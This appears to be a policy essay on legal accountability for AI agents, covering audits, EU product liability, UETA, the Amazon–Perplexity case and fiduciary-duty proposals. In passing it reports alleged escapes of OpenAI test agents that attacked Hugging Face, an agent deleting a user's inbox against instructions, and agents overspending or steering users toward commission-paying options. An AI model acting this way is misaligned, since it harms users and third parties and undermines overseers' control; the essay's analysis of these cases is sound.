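In September Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators permanently and give them access like an employee's, and its chief executive named METR as an example. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority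 METR has.

The October review is evidence that METR does not simply approve what it sees. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic decided what METR could examine and could have blocked publication of the result. Anthropic published the criticism when the overall verdict was still "low risk", and nobody knows what it would do with a worse verdict.

### Audits required by law

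Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each large developer of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. The law also requires publication of the reports and checks for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

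Lawyers already disagree about what the audit covers. Skadden says it covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law's obligations. DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Under DLA Piper's reading, a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

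The law makes the audit mandatory, but the developer still picks and hires the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even after being screened for other conflicts of interest. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund instead.

Illinois also does not require checks on whether an assistant steers its users towards a sponsor. European law comes closer to requiring them. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must now assess systemic risks, submit to independent audits and give qualified researchers access to data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take systemic risks to include risks to people who shop online. With enough access, researchers could directly compare recommendations with advertising income, instead of inferring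 a link from thousands of matched requests.

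## Who is liable when a delegated system harms its user?

An audit can show that a service harmed its users, but it does not compensate them. The traveller with the booking agent could lose out in several ways, each covered by a different body of law.

| What happens | Main legal routes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the agent's software wipes the photos on the traveller's laptop | Product liability in the EU; often negligence or contract elsewhere | Proving the fault |
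| The agent spends $1,400 on a non-refundable ticket, although the traveller set a limit of $900 | A claim against the agent's operator; occasionally, cancelling the purchase | The operator's terms of service |
| The agent buys the $880 ticket because the site earns a commission, and never mentions the $560 one | Misrepresentation and consumer-protection law | Nobody promised the cheapest ticket |

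### Defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

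A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test does not cover usefulness, so an assistant is not defective merely because it finds unappealing hotels. Manufacturers cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding warnings, or exclude their liability by contract. They are also liable for defects that their own updates introduce and for harmful behaviour that a product learns after it is sold.

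The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property or data. The traveller could claim for the photos, unless a free backup existed, but not for the $320 overpayment. Betterment's clients could not have claimed for their lost tax benefits either. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* cites bad career advice from a language model as another example of harm the law does not cover.

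A European who lost an inbox as Summer Yue did might still get no compensation. The directive doesn't cover the loss of emails used even partly for work. It also exempts free and open-source software, such as OpenClaw, if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. The company that trained the underlying model would be liable only if the model itself was defective, and the experiments on compaction suggest that the fault lay mostly in the summarising software around it. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would be much easier to hold liable, because it would be responsible for the free components too.

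### Where the directive applies

The new rules cover products marketed from December 9, 2026. The original text covered only those marketed "after" that date, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction brought the start forward by a day. An assistant already on the market stays under the old rules until a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes it legally a new product.

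Each member state also has to pass its own law. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on October 27. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed Lithuania as unfinished in November, but Reed Smith gives the number of the Lithuanian act and the date parliament adopted it. Other states may have finished since; the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament. Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

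The delay matters to injured people because a directive binds governments, and a claimant generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

Britain is further behind. In October its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed strict liability for software and AI. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the final report should follow late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

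### Wrong advice and the autonomy defence

The EU had planned a companion law on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). People who lose only money therefore still depend on older law, which is sometimes enough.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

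In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it applies ordinary principles that many of them share.

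The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. A California statute, AB 316, has barred a similar argument since January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Summaries can make this law sound broader than it is. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes it as a ban on arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. Under the law's text, a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. The law also creates no new right to sue, so a user of a faulty agent in California still has to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other wrong, but the company cannot defend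 itself by arguing that its software acted autonomously.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The traveller with the $1,400 ticket has two possible opponents, the airline that sold it and the company that runs the agent.

The main American law in a dispute with the airline is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state has adopted except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures. Section 14 of UETA provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The definition covers any program that someone uses to act without human review, so it fits an AI agent. The airline can therefore argue that the traveller has bought the ticket.

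Section 10 lets a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program avoid the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report the error, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A contract cannot take this right away.

Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford, mentions this section as a way to handle agents' errors. But the section refers to an error "made by the individual", so it fits a person who types 11 tickets instead of 1 much better than it fits the traveller, whose agent made the error. A court might treat the agent as the traveller's tool and its error as the traveller's own. But most airline sites show a confirmation page, and that probably counts as a chance to correct the order even if only software saw it. Where the section doesn't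 apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, and it seldom releases a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

That leaves the company behind the agent. According to Consumer Reports, such a company can accept a duty to put the user first, promise specific services under a contract, or supply a tool and leave all the risk with the user. Some companies' terms already leave all the risk with the user. Courts do not always enforce such terms, especially against consumers, but the traveller would first have to persuade a court not to enforce them.

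The law of agency may offer another route. A human agent who spends more than the client allowed normally owes the client the loss. An AI system cannot owe anything, but the company that supplies it might. According to PYMNTS, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The claimants were applicants, not Workday's customers, and the court had not decided whether they were right. Even so, the case shows that a software company cannot count on avoiding responsibility just because someone else chose to use its product.

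### Who visits the website?

A user's agent may need to visit many shops to find a cheaper ticket, and a shop may not want it there. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser could log into customers' Amazon accounts and buy things for them. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the order never took effect because of higher-court stays during the appeal.

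On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order. The decision depended on how the assistant works. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the user's computer sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site.

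Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court turned down its latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to the district court.

The ruling protects people's ability to send an agent shopping, but it does little to settle who pays when the agent makes a mistake. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. The result might also be different for an agent that connected to the shop from its operator's own servers.

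If the user is the visitor, the user may also be the one who breaks the shop's rules. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. UETA also supports holding the user responsible. Treating an agent as the user's tool protects the user's choice of agent, but it also makes the user answerable to outsiders for what the agent does.

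California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns harm to third parties rather than to users. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a poorly secured environment, and that hundreds of its agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents over 80 times* (Rijo, 2026), the state has proved none of this in court, and its complaint includes no response from OpenAI.

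The state's lawsuit against OpenAI claims unfair competition and public nuisance, under laws that long predate AI agents. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. The penalties would go to the state and county, so a win would not compensate any ChatGPT user, but it would show that a government can use general laws against careless testing.

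### When the system works as designed

The commission on the $880 ticket is the hardest harm to bring before a court, because the agent followed its instructions, no data disappeared, and the traveller got a ticket that met every stated requirement.

If the site said it had found the cheapest ticket, the traveller could sue for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. If it said nothing, they would have to rely on a law against hidden payments. European consumer law bans search results that do not clearly disclose payment for a higher ranking, and lets consumers seek compensation for unfair practices. A court would have to decide whether an assistant's single recommendation counts as a search result. In the United States, federal law forbids deceptive business practices, but customers cannot sue under it, so they have to use state laws, which vary, or wait for the Federal Trade Commission to act.

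These laws mostly require companies to disclose a conflict of interest, not to remove it. A booking site that clearly discloses that hotels and airlines pay for recommendations has a good defence, even if its customers ignore the disclosure. Investment advisers already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which goes further than disclosure, and some scholars want to extend a similar duty to AI agents.

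Each person's loss is also small. Few people would sue over $320, and many American companies require customers to bring disputes one at a time in private arbitration. A site that overcharged 100,000 travellers by that amount would take $32 million, but might never face a claim large enough for a lawyer to take on.

### What a claimant has to prove

A user with a good legal claim can still lose for lack of evidence, and the company usually holds most of it.

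| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the agent's actions | The agent deleted the files, rather than the user or a thief | The operator |
| The instructions in force at the time | What the user asked for, what the system prompt added, and whether the software had dropped anything | The user has their own messages; the operator has the rest |
| The version of the model and software | Whether an update introduced the fault or removed it | The operator and developer |

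Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which settled what it had told him. Air Canada relied on contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part of them. An agent's user may not have a record like Moffatt's screenshot. Yue could show the message in which she told her agent to wait, but in a lawsuit she would also need the summary that apparently omitted that instruction.

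When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides who wins. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product lacks a log that the law requires, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A claimant who still faces excessive technical difficulty after disclosure needs to show only that a defect was likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

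The rule about logs is of limited help because it applies only where another law requires logs. The EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems, but an ordinary shopping assistant is unlikely to be one. Germany's new law also helps by letting courts order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers. A third party can refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption of defect, according to A&O Shearman.

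English law presumes the opposite, that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Computers usually do work correctly, but that is weak evidence about who is right in a dispute, because courts see only the cases in which somebody contests the result. In an invented example, a system handles a million transactions and gets one in 10,000 wrong. All 100 people affected complain, as do 25 other customers who are mistaken or lying. The computer is right 99.99% of the time, yet it is at fault in 100 of the 125 disputes, or 80%.

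The presumption also requires evidence from the party least likely to have it, as the subpostmasters who disputed Horizon's figures discovered. A 1984 statute had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, partly because it was hard to apply to complex systems.

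Bringing back the old rule would not be enough. It was in force when a court convicted John Munden on the word of the man who had written his bank's software. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, has proposed a more practical rule. A party that relies on a computer's output would first disclose the system's known errors, audits and record of changes. If these raised doubts, the party would have to prove the system reliable. A court would learn much more from this evidence than from a general assurance that the computer worked.

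In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption with a call for evidence on whether and how to change it, in criminal cases only. A reform limited to those cases would help someone wrongly accused of a crime because of a company's software, but not a user who sues an operator in a civil court over a missing refund.

### Does strict liability improve services or deter them?

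The argument for strict liability is that it makes the company pay for harm it can prevent. In an invented example, an email assistant destroys data worth $2,000 for one user in 1,000 each year, an average loss of $2 per user. An extra check costs 50 cents per user and cuts the rate to one in 5,000, or 40 cents per user. If the company never pays for lost data, it saves 50 cents per user by leaving the check out, unless enough customers notice and leave. Strict liability would give it a reason to install the check, because its total expense for the check and the remaining losses would be 90 cents per user instead of $2.

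A negligence rule could have the same effect if courts always knew which checks a careful company would install. With complex software they often don't, and the user has to prove it. Strict liability leaves the choice of checks to the company, which has the best information.

Too much liability can make a company withdraw a useful service. In the same example, suppose each dollar of compensation costs the company another dollar in legal fees and false claims. Even with the check, it now spends $1.30 per user. If the assistant is worth only $1 per user more than it costs to run, the company withdraws it, although it would do more good than harm. Small developers may withdraw sooner than large ones, because the cost of a single lawsuit can exceed their income.

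At a hearing reported in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a representative of Germany's chambers of commerce warned that the reform implementing the directive could make products more expensive and endanger Germany as a place to do business. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* argues that the directive's presumptions could significantly reduce the claimant's burden of proof. At the same hearing, the law professor Gerhard Wagner pointed out that disclosure can also prevent lawsuits, because a company with good evidence has a reason to show it early and deter a hopeless claim.

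A survey cited by Computer Weekly found that 53% of German companies named legal uncertainty as the biggest obstacle to using AI. This only weakly supports the worry about deterrence, because the companies were complaining about unclear law, and a clear rule that the manufacturer pays might make them more willing to buy AI products. The American banks' experience with disputed withdrawals suggests that compensating customers need not ruin a company, but not that it makes a company more careful. Nobody can have measured the directive's effects yet, because it has only just begun to apply or is about to.

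The directive also limits the burden on companies, most of all by excluding pure economic loss. This is the harm a shopping assistant is most likely to cause, so the exclusion rules out most of the lawsuits that could drive such assistants off the market. For these services, the directive is more likely to deter too little than too much.

Another limit could matter more for trained systems. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may narrow this defence, and Finland excludes it. The developer of a language model might argue that no one can foresee everything the model will do, but that argument should fail for a kind of fault that researchers have already described. For example, since 2026 it has been hard to claim that nobody could know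 an agent may lose its user's instructions when software summarises a long session. The defence is stronger for a failure that no one has seen before, and the first user to suffer it may have to bear the loss.

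## Should operators owe users a duty of loyalty?

If a human assistant had bought the traveller's $880 ticket and secretly kept the airline's commission, that would have breached the assistant's duty of loyalty. The traveller would not have to show that the ticket was defective or that anyone had lied. Several scholars and a bill in the US Senate would place a similar duty on the companies behind AI agents.

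### What loyalty requires of a lawyer or an adviser

A *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer, trustee or investment adviser, has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Fiduciaries owe their clients both care and loyalty, and ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) gives examples of the difference. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline may have failed in care, while one who conceals a conflict of interest may have failed in loyalty. An adviser who recommends a product he doesn't understand is careless, but one who keeps trading in a client's account to earn fees is disloyal, even if he understands the products perfectly.

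Loyalty also rules out secret profits. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a hypothetical agent whose client asks him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills her for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The client got her widgets at the price she expected, but the $1,000 belonged to her. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is no worse off.

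A client's consent can relax these rules. American investment advisers owe their clients a strong duty of loyalty, but they may keep a profitable conflict of interest if they disclose it fully enough for clients to give informed consent and the clients stay. This helps explain how Schwab could keep its cash requirement after it improved its disclosures.

### Why agency law does not settle the matter

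In law, agency begins when one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so any duty of loyalty would have to fall on a company. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose one without new legislation. Agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and a user has no such control over the company that runs a booking service. They therefore treat agency law as a model for a new statute.

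*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, by the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), bases the duty on a company's conduct. Someone can become a fiduciary, whatever their job title, by undertaking, even implicitly, to act in another person's interest, if that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. Lange argues that a company makes such an undertaking when it designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, and that a disclaimer in the contract need not cancel it. His argument is plausible for an assistant that someone has used for months and told about their finances, but weaker for a single hotel search. He offers it as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a basis for lawsuits.

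Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent picks one at $450 over an identical one at $425 because the seller has a deal with the agent's operator. The agent was helpful, and the user, who never saw the $425 offer, noticed no harm. Riedl and Desai would therefore add loyalty as a goal, except where it would mean breaking the law. They expect companies to have a selfish reason to train for loyalty, since courts tend to favour firms that adopted good practices early. For example, eBay spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits and other fraud, which helped it win when the jeweller Tiffany sued.

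### The Stanford proposal

In August 2026 Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, proposed that Congress make the developers and operators of some AI agents fiduciaries. The companies would have four obligations:

1. They would disclose any commercial tie that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
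2. They would not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" the users' interests.
3. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions. Advertising, model training and any other use would require informed consent.
4. They would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas such as finance.

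The third obligation would apply even when no user is harmed. For example, a company that runs a shopping agent learns what its users buy from rival shops, and it could not use that knowledge to plan its own product range without asking the users.

The proposal is narrow in other respects. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority the user has given it for a task, and only to that task. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company that serves a pension plan a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, such as controlling the plan's assets. They would also start with sectors that already have fiduciaries, such as healthcare and finance. A law that began there might not cover travel for years, although one of their examples is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated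 hotel.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would not rely on disclosure alone, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and another service they can use. An agent's user may never see the options it rejected, and the agent may accept a website's terms on the user's behalf. The bookshop experiment, in which labels barely changed what people chose, supports this view. Private lawsuits would not be enough either, since users seldom discover this kind of steering and usually lose little by it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including cases where an agent causes financial damage or departs badly from its instructions. Such reports would help more with failures like deleted inboxes than with hidden commissions, which a company has little reason to classify as incidents.

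### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee later that month (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) and has not become law.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) combines a duty of loyalty with a right of access. Users could appoint an agent of their choice to act for them on any large online platform, which the June text defines as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to admit these agents on fair terms. In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and take on duties towards the user.

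Under the June text, an agent may not manage a user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It must also avoid foreseeable harm, respect the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary prudence and keep records the user can see. Providers may charge a fee but may not use the data for advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine describes much the same duties in the version Warner introduced.

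The draft's clause on benefit, which is meant to prevent self-dealing, should name the company that runs the software. It refers only to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as the software itself, but a commission benefits the company. A court would probably read the clause to cover the company anyway, and the rules on harm and expectations might prohibit the same conduct.

The penalties could be large, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, and existing law allows it to seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of one of its rules. If a company earned a $25 commission on each steered booking and expected to pay $50,000 for each one the FTC detected, a detection rate of one in 2,000 would cancel out its commissions. But courts often set far lower penalties, and somebody still has to detect the steering. The fines would not repay the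 traveller, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

### A partner hotel and a cheaper equal

A traveller asks an agent to book a quiet room near the station for less than $250. Two hotels are equally good. One charges $230 and pays the agent's operator a $25 commission, and the other charges $190 and pays nothing.

| Rule | May the operator book the $230 room? |
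|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Yes, if it clearly tells the traveller about the commission |
| The duty of a human agent | Only if the traveller knows about the commission and the cheaper room, and agrees |
| The Stanford proposal, if it covered travel | Probably not, because the traveller pays $40 more for nothing |
| The June text of the AI AGENT Act | No, and a clause in the operator's terms of service could not permit it |

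If both rooms cost $190, the traveller loses nothing by staying at the partner hotel. A human agent would still have to disclose the $25 commission and hand it over unless the traveller let him keep it. Under the Stanford proposal, the operator would also have to disclose the commission but could probably keep it.

The case is harder if the partner hotel costs $200 and has slightly better reviews. Reasonable people could choose either hotel, so the booking alone cannot show that the agent was disloyal. A better test is whether the agent would have made the same choice without the commission.

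An agent that searched only partner hotels could pass this test and still miss the $190 room, just as the traveller's earlier agent missed the $560 ticket. The duty of care has to cover this case, because a prudent person looking for a room would check more than one source, or at least tell the client that they had not.

The June text also says that no form of consent can waive the duties, and a court would have to ignore any contradictory terms when deciding what the user could reasonably expect. This would apply even to a free agent that books only partner hotels and explains this in large print, a deal some travellers would happily accept. The operator could argue that a free service leaves the user better off overall, but that argument might fail. The rule protects the many people who click "agree" without reading, but it may keep such services from people who read the terms and like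 them.

### Can a loyal agent refuse its user?

Developers have to stop their models from helping users commit fraud or build weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both rank at least some of their own rules above a user's instructions. A critic could fairly argue that such companies cannot promise users undivided loyalty, and that a duty every company must break will soon become meaningless.

Human fiduciaries have never had to do everything their clients ask. A lawyer must refuse to help a client commit a crime, and the refusal is not disloyal, because loyalty forbids sacrificing the client for the fiduciary's own benefit. According to Lange, a developer may change an assistant to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect children, provided that this is the real reason and the developer tells users about the change.

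This answers the objection for safety rules, but developers also have values unrelated to safety or profit. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that has to buy a record player and passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end cruelty to animals, a cause the agent was trained to favour. They consider this disloyal, however good the cause. An agent could mention the other seller and let the user decide, but it should not spend the user's money to support its developer's values without telling the user.

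Companies may also describe a commercial restriction as a safety measure. For example, a shop could block rival agents "for security". The June text would let platforms set security standards, but they would have to report each refusal to the FTC, which could overturn it.

### Shareholders and users

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier proposal by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries". They pointed out that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A doctor can make a good living by treating patients well, but Facebook earned more when people spent more time on the site and revealed more about themselves. A strict duty to users would therefore threaten the company's whole way of making money, while a mild one would change very little. Khan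 and Pozen also feared that the reassuring word "fiduciary" would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up.

Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies also have shareholders, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override their duties to shareholders. This deals with the legal conflict, since directors may not break the law for profit, but it does not remove the profit motive. Schwab had shareholders and owed its clients a duty of loyalty, but that duty did not end its cash requirement.

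Lange's paper shows how demanding a serious duty would be. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. If not, he must neutralise it, so that it does not affect his judgment, and if he cannot do that either, he must stop the activity. Lange applies this to the measures that companies use when they train and adjust their assistants:

| What the company optimises | Is there a conflict of interest? |
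|---|---|
| Signs that users benefited | No |
| User satisfaction | Not at first, because this is an imperfect measure and a matter of care. It becomes a conflict if the company knows the measure is failing and leaves it alone to keep users engaged. |
| Engagement, when tied to keeping users or earning revenue | Yes, even if no user has come to harm |

He would neutralise the conflict in the last row by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, requiring independent reviews and recording the reasons for each decision. But he concedes that engagement is hard to separate from the training target with current methods. If the two cannot be separated, his rule would require companies to stop optimising for engagement, and Khan and Pozen might well reply that they had already made this point.

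Their objection is weaker for an agent that books hotels. A commission is a separate sum of money, so the operator can keep it out of the ranking and let someone check that it has done so. The operator can also charge a fee instead of taking commissions. A company that depends on advertising or on time spent in conversation has no such easy way to avoid the conflict of interest.

### Vague duties and small companies

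"Best interests" can be interpreted in many ways. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks which vape is best. A loyal agent might answer, warn about the health risks or refuse. Erickson would usually have it give the information with a warning, but concedes that the line is hard to draw and may differ between cultures. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the more ordinary example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and might get one that costs much more than they expected.

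Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Statutes have gaps, as contracts do, so the law sets an open standard and lets courts apply it. Deciding what is best for someone is difficult, but it is much easier to tell whether a company took money to recommend something worse. A duty that only prohibited such payments would avoid most arguments about vapes and leave the vague request for a good hotel to the duty of care.

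A duty of loyalty could also help the large companies it is meant to restrain, because smaller competitors would find it harder to afford. To take hypothetical figures, if registration, records and audits cost every provider $500,000 a year, a startup with 100,000 users would pay $5 per user, while a company with 100 million would pay half a cent. If startups gave up, users would be left with agents from the platforms whose interests had raised concern. Amazon's "Alexa for Shopping", for example, draws on a customer's purchase history and recommends products, and Genasci Smith and colleagues complain that customers are not told how it weighs Amazon's own profits.

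Warner's bill tries to prevent this by giving small providers access to the large platforms. Under the June text, the FTC could let providers register by certifying their own compliance, and a platform that connected its own agent would have to offer competitors an equivalent connection. These measures could help a startup more than the paperwork hurts it, but only if the access works. Platforms could set usage limits and charge for heavy use, and a startup might run out of money while waiting for the FTC to review a fee. Exempting very small providers from the audits, but not from the rule against self-dealing, would reduce the risk further.

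### Other ways to get an honest agent

A law could remove the conflict of interest instead of telling companies to resist it. The mildest form is Lange's separation of staff, though both groups would still report to the same executives. A stricter form would forbid anyone who runs an agent from taking money from the sellers it chooses between. ZwillGen suggests a similar ban on payments that set a developer's revenue against its users' interests. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions from product providers for most retail investment advice. Advisers then had to charge clients directly, and many people with small savings were unwilling or unable to pay. A ban on commissions would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, but it could end agents that people like and use for free. It would not stop a company from favouring its own products unless the law also separated the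 agent business from the business selling those products.

Users can also run their own agents, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw. This removes the separate operator, though the model's training may still bias its choices, and the tools it calls may return ads. The user also has to fix any errors or bear the consequences alone. The June text would count such a person as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before her agent used a platform's special connection. That seems excessive for someone with no users but herself. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, so she might avoid the requirement by using one.

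Competition would help more if people could tell which agents are loyal. Consumer Reports suggests that a promise to act as a fiduciary could attract customers. But suppose a loyal agent charges $6 per booking, while a free one steers people to rooms that cost $40 more. Someone who cannot see the steering will choose the free agent and end up $34 worse off, and the loyal company may go out of business. Consumer Reports is working on tests that would show shoppers which agents are loyal. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends combining competition with fiduciary duties and audits, which makes sense because competition rewards loyalty only when someone can measure it.

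The FTC (2026) has proposed stronger disclosure. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Although the statement is not mainly about commissions, a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* covers steering away from any objective that users set or reasonably expect, which could include finding a cheap hotel. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, a company would have to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible".

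Few operators would want to print such a notice above a hotel recommendation, so the rule might discourage steering even if users ignored the notice. But an operator willing to print it could keep taking commissions, which a duty of loyalty might forbid. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that this was not the time for new laws and that companies are already responsible for what their agents do. Under that approach, the FTC could pursue an operator that advertised an impartial agent and secretly sold its recommendations, but it would have a much weaker case against one that made no such claim.
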